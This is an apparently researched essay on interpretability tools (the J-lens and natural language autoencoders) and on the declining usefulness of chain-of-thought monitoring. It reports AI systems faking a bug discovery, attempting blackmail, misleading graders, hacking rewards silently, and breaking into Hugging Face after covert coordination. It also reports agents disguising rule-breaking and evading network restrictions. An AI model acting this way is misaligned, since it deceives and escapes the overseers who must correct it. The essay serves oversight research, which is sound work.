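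### The J-lens

Anthropic's J-lens, released in July 2026, measures how a small change to an activation affects the words a model is likely to produce, both immediately and later on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) averaged this effect over a thousand texts to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to do in one text. Because the J-lens doesn't use a second language model, it avoids the risk that the second model will make something up.

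For each layer, the result is a matrix, or table of numbers, *J*. The lens reads an activation *h* by computing

softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Here *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for possible next tokens. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens, most of them words or parts of words.

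In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens ranked the word *nine* highly in the middle layers and *seven* in later ones, though the model wrote neither. So the lens can show steps in a calculation that don't appear in the output, without anyone specifying what to look for.

But the list doesn't show how the model is combining the words, which was the problem with *kill* and *humans*, and it can also leave the model's attitude unclear. After failing to find a bug in some software, Claude Opus 4.6 decided to insert one and present it as a discovery, and the word *fake* appeared in the lens as it did so. The same word appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that the search results it had received were fabricated. In the first case the model intended to fake something, and in the second it believed that somebody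 else had.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether some of the concepts detected by the lens affected the model's behaviour. They placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed words such as *fake* and *fictional*. When the researchers removed those concepts from the model's activations, the share of responses that described the situation as a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The lens had therefore detected concepts that affected the model's behaviour.

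The representations that the lens reads never account for more than about 10 percent of the variation in an activation. The model can also use information without the corresponding word appearing in the lens. For example, Claude continued a story correctly in the past tense without *past* showing up, but the word appeared when the researchers asked when the story was set. Gurnee and colleagues think heavily practised misbehaviour might likewise become automatic enough not to show up in the lens. They don't claim that monitoring these representations would be enough for safety.

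### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in sentences without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced the method in May 2026, made both of its parts from copies of the model they were studying. The verbalizer turns a single activation into a description, usually of four or five short passages, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

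The idea is that a description must contain information about the activation if another model can use it to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. To calculate it, one subtracts each number in the rebuilt activation from the corresponding number in the original, squares the differences and adds them up.

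Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction loss) / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²)

Here *m* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced *m*, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing *m* gave an error of 10 and the NLA gave an error of 3, the NLA would score 0.7.

Without further training, copies of the model produce nonsense because they have never had to read an activation as if it were a word. The researchers therefore took ordinary passages and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between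 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions.

The score treats all variation in a model's activations alike, whether or not it affects what the model does, so it doesn't show that the descriptions capture 60 to 80 percent of the model's thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of a concept's representation visible to the J-lens contained only 6 to 7 percent of the variation. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest. An NLA could therefore in principle score 0.9 and leave out the small part that determines what the model says.

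### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The reconstruction loss doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing true descriptions. Suppose an activation comes from a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the verbalizer wrongly writes that the passage mentions a particular king. The king's name may still help the reconstructor, because activations for texts about the dynasty probably resemble activations for texts about its kings.

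Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims of this sort. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than names and supposed quotations. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak test of whether a particular claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, even though reconstruction improved.

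The two parts could also develop a private code, in which a description means one thing to a person and something else to the reconstructor. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up. The researchers checked the finished NLAs for a subtler code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

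The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred. The researchers could measure false claims about a text by checking them against the text, but they had no equivalent record of what the model was thinking. Their error rates therefore apply to statements such as "the passage mentions a king" and may not apply to statements such as "the model suspects a trick".

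The researchers deal with this partly by trusting a claim more when it recurs at several tokens, and by testing it in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the NLA's description at the end of the first line suggested that the model was already planning to use "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a mouse-related rhyme. The description had identified something that influenced the poem, though evidently not everything that did.

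Because an NLA doesn't need a question, it can reveal things that researchers probably wouldn't think to ask an oracle about. Another example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker very early. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They eventually found faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

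### Unspoken suspicion of a test

The largest published study of NLAs on a safety question concerns evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used sixteen evaluations, seven of the model's alignment and nine of its abilities. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and generated an NLA description for each token. An automated grader decided whether each description showed awareness of a test, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them.

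For comparison, the same method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4 percent) of people at Anthropic using Claude for coding. Both were about designing evaluations, so the method had probably detected the topic of the conversation rather than a belief about it.

The measured rate of evaluation awareness was above 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, so someone reading only its writing would have found no evaluation awareness.

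The 5 percent threshold is rather imprecise. The researchers found two false alarms in only 50 coding transcripts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 14 percent. An evaluation that scored 6 percent is therefore weak evidence on its own.

The better evidence comes from changing how much a situation resembled a test. The researchers rewrote exam-style questions as requests a real user might send. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Across eleven evaluations, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In a separate experiment on six evaluations, they adjusted the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being in a test, and measured awareness moved in the expected direction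 on all six.

These results are evidence that NLAs detect something related to the model's belief that it is in a test, but they don't show how strongly the model holds that belief. A rate of 20 percent means that the grader flagged one transcript in five, not that the model had a credence of 0.2. The rate also depends on the number of tokens sampled, here 50, because a larger sample gives more chances to find a suspicious description.

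On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected less awareness of being tested than the model had stated in writing, where anyone reading the transcript could have found it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is because the responses were thousands of tokens long and mentioned the test only briefly. If 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response discuss the test, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all of them about 60 percent of the time. But sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, because even tokens right next to the written statement had descriptions that didn't mention a test. A somewhat larger sample might therefore not have helped much.

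### A misled grader and a hidden aim

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its auditors used an NLA to find what looks like an intention. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a line that read "No_macro_used=True". The line is false, but a careless programmer might have written it by mistake. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was thinking about a grader that it presumed would check its work, and regarded the line as a way to mislead that grader, though none of this appeared in what the model wrote.

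If the descriptions are right, a log of this episode would contain a belief (that a grader would check the code), an intention (to mislead it) and an action (adding the line). This is close in form to Chalmers's chess log. But nobody can look up what Mythos Preview intended, and the published account doesn't include an experiment that changed the supposed belief to see what happened.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried such an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in a much simpler setting. They asked it for a random odd number, while a formula in its instructions implied that it would earn a reward for an even one. The model usually answered with an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers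 much more often. This is quite good evidence that the description had captured a belief that affected the answer, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the result doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

NLAs have also helped auditors find an aim that researchers had planted in a model organism, which is a deliberately flawed model. This one was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, trained partly on invented documents about an Oxford study. According to these documents, the systems that score AI answers during training share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

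The auditor was an AI agent based on another Claude model. It succeeded if it discovered that the model behaved oddly because it knew about the scoring systems' biases and was exploiting them. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably achieved. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions of it as an example of a known bias in reward models. A sparse autoencoder revealed a unit for chocolate in recipes but nothing about the reason for it.

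Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model organism of the same design. The words *reward* and *bias* ranked highly, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" These words would be a useful clue, but an auditor would have to work out how they were related. The NLA's output described more of that relationship.

NLAs helped in some respects, but agents with them found no more of the individual odd preferences than agents without them. When agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. These tests also don't establish how far success with a planted aim carries over to an aim that nobody planted.

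On the four tests, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Output | Attitudes | Finds unasked-for thoughts? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | One chosen concept or proposition | Mostly belief | No | Known answers, then changing the activation |
| Propositional probes | Propositions built from three relations | Belief | Only within those relations | Passages with known facts |
| Sparse autoencoders | Mostly concepts | Unclear | Yes | Amplifying a unit |
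| Activation oracles | Sentences | Any that people ask about | Seldom | Models with planted secrets |
| J-lens | Ranked single tokens | Left to the reader | Yes | Removing or swapping a concept |
| NLAs | Sentences | Any, but not reliably labelled | Yes | Other tools, edited descriptions, planted aims |

NLAs come closest to producing a thought log, but they weren't designed to. Their training starts from summaries of what would help a model predict the next words of a text, and many of their descriptions are about the text's genre and format. A typical description might be "this is a safety evaluation context", with no credence attached. A reader has to decide whether to record that as one of the model's beliefs.

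### Gaps that better engineering could close

An NLA reads only one layer of a network, and the choice of layer can greatly affect its explanations. In the audit of the model organism, explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models. Those from NLAs trained on layers about two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned some of the odd preferences but not the reason for them. Developers could train NLAs on several layers, though each one takes a lot of compute. An NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small model, took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on sixteen high-end chips.

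Applying the J-lens to every layer takes little compute, but its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to detect it. A better lens might settle the question.

Tokens go unsampled mainly because describing all of them takes too much compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. A transcript of that length is roughly the longest that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider practical, and audits often involve longer ones. Describing only 50 of its tokens would take about 25,000 tokens but leave out 99.5 percent of the transcript.

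Cheaper computing or a better way of choosing tokens would reduce this gap. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it could serve as the low-compute first check in Nanda's arrangement, with an NLA applied to the passages the J-lens flags and a few random ones.

Researchers can reduce invented details by comparing descriptions across neighbouring tokens, discarding claims that contradict the text, and perhaps training verbalizers to express uncertainty. Better training examples also seem to help a little, judging by the improved oracles. But these remedies work best for claims that researchers can check. To test claims about what a model believes or wants, they need indirect tests like the one with odd and even numbers, and they can't run one for every line of a log.

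### Gaps that may be permanent

Some information in a model may be hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They call this worry speculative and say that it hasn't seemed to limit their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because auditors who rely on written descriptions would have trouble noticing what the descriptions can't express.

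If such information exists, longer descriptions or more computing might not help. A probe could still find it, but only if researchers suspected it was there and had examples to train on. Sparse autoencoders might reveal it as an unfamiliar unit without researchers suspecting it first, but they would then have to work out what the unit meant. So tools that write sentences may always miss this information, even if other interpretability methods can find it.

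Dispositional attitudes are a more definite problem, because every method in the table reads activations, which depend on the current text. For example, the oracles recovered facts about invented people only after the prompt supplied a name.

Some long-standing aims may be easier to find than this suggests. The J-lens detected *reward* and *bias* in the model organism while it was answering a multiplication question, so at least one trained-in aim was detectable even when it was irrelevant to the task. But that model had been trained to satisfy its scoring system across many kinds of task. An aim that applied only in rare circumstances, such as a change of government, might not be detectable in ordinary conversations.

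Auditors can try to activate such aims by varying the prompts, but they can't try every situation. The alternative is to read the weights directly. Karvonen and colleagues mention early work in which researchers trained language models to describe how a small set of changed weights affects a model's behaviour. This is still far from listing everything that a model's weights dispose it to believe or want. A tool that reads only activations can never produce such a list, and it remains open whether another kind of tool could.

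## Whether written reasoning remains a usable log

Many language models already write something close to a thought log. Their chains of thought are in sentences and often include what the model is trying to do and how sure it is. Chalmers calls this output "pre-interpreted", because nobody has to translate it from numbers, and thinks it could in the best case serve as a sort of thought logging. A developer can have another model, called a chain-of-thought monitor, read the reasoning and flag anything worrying, without needing a verbalizer or probe.

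### Why hard tasks put reasoning on the page

In hard tasks, a model does part of its reasoning by writing the chain of thought, so it can't omit steps as freely as it could if the text were only a commentary on thinking that happened elsewhere. Tomek Korbak explains why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on a position paper he co-wrote in 2025. Most language models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result from an upper layer can't go back down to a lower one. To build on that result from the bottom of the stack, the model has to write a token and read it back in. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack has room for must therefore pass through the text.

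People do something similar when they multiply numbers. They can manage small ones in their heads, but beyond a certain size they have to write the partial results on paper, where anyone looking can see their progress.

This argument shows only that a model must write something. The writing is readable because models learn from human language, and Korbak warns that long reinforcement learning could make it less readable. Some models already use words in odd ways. His second reason for optimism was that models told to keep certain information out of their reasoning often couldn't.

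Chalmers has three reservations about treating a chain of thought as a log. It may be unfaithful, misdescribing what went on inside the model. He cites a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that models often gave false reasons for their answers. A chain of thought is also likely to omit important beliefs and goals. Finally, the method works only for systems that reason in a chain of thought. We could get another system to produce one, but we would have little reason to trust it because the text would play no part in the system's decisions.

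The third reservation puzzled one forum reader, who pointed out that ordinary language models can produce chains of thought too. Another replied that Chalmers meant cases where the system hadn't used one, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, or a language model that answers immediately and is asked afterwards how it reached the answer. Its explanation could then be entirely made up. On this reading, the reservation applies to particular answers as well as to kinds of system, since the same model might produce a useful log for a hard problem but none for an easy one.

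### What the tests of 2025 found

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested the faithfulness of models' chains of thought. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

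Researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. A monitor that relied on the models to mention the flaw would have missed nearly all of the exploitation in those settings.

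Both models were less faithful on the harder of two sets of questions, which seems to contradict Korbak's claim that faithfulness rises with difficulty. The difference may depend on whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task. Copying an answer from a hint is easy however hard the chemistry question is, and a model can do it without writing anything about the hint. Korbak thinks the case against chains of thought is sometimes overstated because researchers test them on tasks that don't require one. But some dangerous decisions, such as overlooking a security rule, might take no more reasoning than trusting a professor's hint.

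A chain of thought can also be useful without being entirely faithful. Researchers call it monitorable if a reader can work out from it what they need to know about the model's behaviour. For example, a model might never mention that it was given a hint, but reason so strangely towards the hinted answer that a careful reader guesses there was one.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a broader set of tests in December of that year. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind it, divide them into three kinds:

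- Intervention tests change something, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few routes to a solution, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and ask whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

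The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally did better when models wrote longer chains of thought. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the models' actions. So at the end of 2025, written reasoning omitted a good deal but still gave monitors much information they couldn't get from behaviour.

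### What transcripts revealed about the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators relied heavily on written reasoning after the July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. On 8 July, OpenAI had begun running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems. Redwood Research reports that the agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the incident was a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

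The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered how to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators could also use the transcripts and the board to work out how the attack came about. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) describes how agents developed a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept such cheats. The attack grew out of that effort. Hugging Face's own records might have shown that somebody had broken in, but probably not that the intruders were trying to do well in a test. A thought log is meant to provide that kind of explanation, and here the agents had largely written it themselves. According to Gizmodo, Ryan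 Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said that a lack of written reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation.

METR's team didn't have a complete enough set of transcripts at first, and OpenAI gave them more in mid-August. Some transcripts had also been altered.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since hundreds of agents were discussing what they were doing. But a test on a known incident doesn't show how the alarm would have looked at the time. If OpenAI had been monitoring 30,000 agents and the monitor had raised a false alarm for one in a thousand, the security team would have had 30 false alarms to deal with as well as the real one. The claim also concerns models that wrote down a lot of their plans, and OpenAI's next major model writes down less.

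### GPT-6 Astra leaves less for a monitor to read

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch announcement acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, citing tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes the findings as largely based on such tests. Readers could conclude that the problem arises only when someone asks the model to evade monitoring.

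But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that monitorability declined in tests where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. Using the tests from December 2025, OpenAI found Astra's chains of thought less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. More of Astra's were also empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, so the main problem there was how little Astra wrote.

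On two tests the gap remained even at longer lengths. In one, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions, much like the hints that Anthropic's researchers tested in 2025. The opinion changed Astra's answers overall, but Astra's chains of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of it. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a person who read only the answers could have learned something that the reasoning left out.

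Astra's wording could also be misleading. When OpenAI gave it coding tasks that required breaking a rule, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol was more likely to say that it was getting round the rule. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a log compiled from Astra's reasoning would still list an innocent-sounding goal in such cases.

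OpenAI also tested how well Astra could control its chain of thought. The tests pair an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Following these instructions is harmless, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for other purposes. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Korbak's second reason for optimism, that models are bad at controlling their reasoning, no longer holds for Astra.

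In one example, Astra was asked which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. It was evidently able to answer without writing down any relevant reasoning, so a reader of its chain of thought would have learned nothing about how it reached the answer.

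OpenAI found that Astra could solve many more kinds of task without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can do this way may be about ten times as long, measured by how long they would take a person. Korbak's argument about working memory could therefore be correct and still apply to fewer tasks each year, because which tasks are "sufficiently difficult" depends on the model.

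OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks it could do only by writing that reasoning out. Astra's chains of thought can still be very informative. In the institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes asked for permission, received only an automated message, and went ahead anyway. In some of these cases, it had written in its chain of thought that the message was automated. Anyone who saw only the action might have thought Astra had mistaken the message for approval.

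### Less writing also makes a model look better behaved

OpenAI was willing to release Astra partly because it seemed better aligned than Sol. In one test, the company had both models continue 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and used a monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged serious problems 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, 53 percent fewer.

But OpenAI says it judged misalignment in this test from the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less about its misbehaviour could have received fewer flags without behaving any better. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because if the two models behaved equally badly, the monitor would have had to catch Astra less than half as often as Sol. It could explain some of the difference, but the two numbers alone don't show how much.

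Tests that measure actions don't have this problem. After the July incident, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard ExploitGym problems and placed a decoy system nearby that they weren't supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. This result is better evidence that Astra really had improved, although OpenAI cautions that the test covers only a narrow set of situations.

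The same test shows how a change in the way models write their reasoning can make other results ambiguous. In 43 percent of a sample of Sol's runs, Sol speculated in its chain of thought about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4 percent for Astra. Astra may have been less interested in other agents, or it may have written down fewer of its thoughts about them. Its actions favour the first explanation, since it arguably tried to make contact in only 0.2 percent of cases. In 2025 it would have been easier to interpret such a drop as a loss of interest.

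### Why more internal computation leaves less on the page

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses a technique called recurrent depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch article, describes Astra's use of the technique as apparently limited.

An ordinary transformer runs each token through its layers once. A network with recurrent depth runs its activations through some of its layers several times before it writes anything. If a network has 100 layers and each does one step of a calculation, it can do 100 consecutive steps before it has to write. Repeating the middle 60 layers three more times raises that to 280. A problem that needs 1,000 consecutive steps would take ten passes without the repetition and four with it, so the minimum number of tokens written along the way would fall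 from nine to three. Real models write far more than this minimum, but repeating layers reduces how much they need to write.

Researchers use "opaque serial depth" to mean the length of the longest calculation a system can do without putting it into words. Redwood Research has proposed a way to measure it, as a stand-in for how much unwritten step-by-step thinking a model can do. The measure is an upper limit, and a model may do less.

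Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said he didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models. He worried that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence and destroy monitorability. Greenblatt worried that future models might do all or nearly all of their reasoning internally. Korbak had already called a move to architectures that allow this probably the most worrying of the threats he listed. He also listed drift away from readable English, and direct and indirect training pressure on what models write.

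OpenAI's researchers are quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. They found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with previous models, and that it accompanied a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning. They are fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the chains of thought, and are still looking for the cause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on X that monitoring might become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture (Fortune, 2026).

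A model could come to write less without any extra loops. Training might teach it to do more in each pass through its layers, much as people who practise mental arithmetic learn to do sums that once required paper. But OpenAI's statement about architecture concerns only Astra's control over its writing. Recurrent depth may still have helped Astra solve more problems without writing, which is where one would most expect it to help.

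Similar changes at Anthropic suggest that the cause isn't specific to one company. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, was already among the most capable models tested at controlling its written thinking, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). These findings also matter to ordinary users because Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, which is available to everyone but has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

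### What developers could do about it

OpenAI's researchers distinguish misbehaviour that is visible in a model's actions from misbehaviour that depends on its reasons for acting. A monitor that sees only actions will probably detect a model deleting a company's files, but it may be unable to determine whether a model did badly in a safety test on purpose. Written reasoning is most useful in the second case, so its decline matters most there. The thinking still happens in the activations, so tools such as natural language autoencoders might recover some of it.

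For now, OpenAI monitors actions and reasoning whenever Astra uses tools, inside the company and for outside customers. It is investigating whether it can reverse Astra's increased control over its reasoning in future models, as well as activation monitoring and training that encourages models to stay readable. The company expects that a few more declines like this one would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, and has promised to explain its approach later.

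Korbak had recommended in his talk that developers measure monitorability and use the results when deciding how to train and release models. OpenAI measured it, published an unflattering result and released Astra anyway, arguing that the model was better aligned. The decision may have been reasonable, but it shows that measuring monitorability doesn't by itself preserve it. A company that gives up a more efficient way of reasoning could also fall behind its competitors, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has suggested that laws may be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

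Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Outsiders could then anticipate a loss of readability, perhaps before a company had built its products around the less readable architecture. In Astra's case, outsiders first learned about recurrent depth from a news report.

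## What an empty log shows when a system has reason to hide

As models write down less of their reasoning, developers will probably rely more on readings of activations, and most of those readings will contain nothing alarming. Suppose a company runs a thought log on a new model for a month and finds no entry about deceiving anyone. The entries would look the same whether the model had no aim to deceive, had one that the logging method couldn't pick up, or had one that training or the model itself kept out of the log.

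### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they can't check their measurements of evaluation awareness against the truth, because a model's underlying beliefs are "unobservable". Researchers have to infer those beliefs from what the model writes, what it does and what its activations seem to contain. A model with a reason to keep a plan out of the log probably has the same reason to write and behave innocently.

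Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discusses the extreme case of a model that has bad aims but does nothing noticeably wrong for many months after release, because it has decided that it must not get caught. Anthropic accepts that such a model's clean record wouldn't be enough to show that it was safe. The company thinks this case is very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because it would expect to see some models try this and fail first. That is reasonable if the ability to hide grows gradually. But the update is about Claude Mythos Preview, which was a bigger jump in capability than earlier releases, so Anthropic gives the argument from past models less weight.

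### Three indirect checks

Model organisms come closest to providing a right answer to check the log against, because researchers know what flaw they trained into the model. If that flaw is missing from the log, they learn that the log can miss things, but if it appears there, they learn only that the log can reveal a flaw of that kind, produced in that way.

By April 2026, Anthropic had tested its alignment audit on model organisms in four exercises. The audit covers much more than internal readings, but the results bear on any method that looks for hidden flaws. It found the flawed models in the earlier exercises but missed the one in the latest exercise, which put bugs into code only in circumstances that the audit didn't create. Anthropic's routine monitoring did detect the behaviour. Only one of the major exercises involved a serious effort to make the flaw hard to find, so the earlier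 successes mostly show that the audit could find flaws that nobody had tried hard to hide.

Researchers can also change something that should change a model's beliefs and check whether the reading changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made tests look more like real requests and then measured less evaluation awareness. This method works well for a model's beliefs about its situation, because researchers control the evidence it sees. It is harder to use for goals, because nobody knows what evidence would make a model drop one.

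A reading can also move in the right direction and still be much too low. Suppose a model suspects a test in 60 percent of artificial conversations and 30 percent of realistic ones, and the log catches half of these cases. The log will show 30 percent and 15 percent, so it will pass the check despite missing half of the model's suspicions in both kinds of conversation.

As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic weakened Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested and checked whether it behaved worse. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. If those representations covered all of the model's suspicion, this result would be good evidence that it wasn't behaving well just for the test. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves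 only when it thinks a situation is real. The small effect on deception could mean that the model had little to hide or that the researchers had left some of its suspicion in place.

The remaining check is to compare methods that work in different ways, since disagreements between them can be very informative. According to *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a Mythos 5 agent that was blocked when it tried to use the internet against its instructions. In its written reasoning, the agent described its next attempt as a harmless test of the connection, but an NLA's output indicated that it was deliberately looking for a way round the restriction. The agent's actions fit the NLA's output better, which gave an investigator a reason to prefer that reading.

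Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they all find nothing wrong, because they may share a blind spot. Probes, the J-lens and NLAs all read activations, so they would all miss an aim that stayed inactive in the weights. Training that happened to hide an aim from one of them might well hide it from the others. A record of actions that the model can't alter would be a more independent check than a fourth way of reading activations.

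### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose researchers plant a hidden aim in 300 models and the log finds every one. If the log's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

If the miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of no misses in 300 tests would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 percent. A higher miss rate would make that result even less likely, so the researchers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n* for *n* tests without a miss, so 3,000 such tests would lower it to about 0.1 percent.

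The tests have to be independent. If the researchers had instead taken 100 transcripts from each of three models, they would have 300 transcripts but only three hidden aims. The sample size for estimating how often the log misses a hidden aim would be three, and catching all three is compatible with a miss rate as high as 63 percent.

Published exercises are often closer to three tests than to 300. In one that Anthropic describes, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three malign models and didn't flag either of the two benign ones. By the same formula, no false alarms in two tests is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 78 percent. These early results come from expensive experiments and are too few to establish a precise rate.

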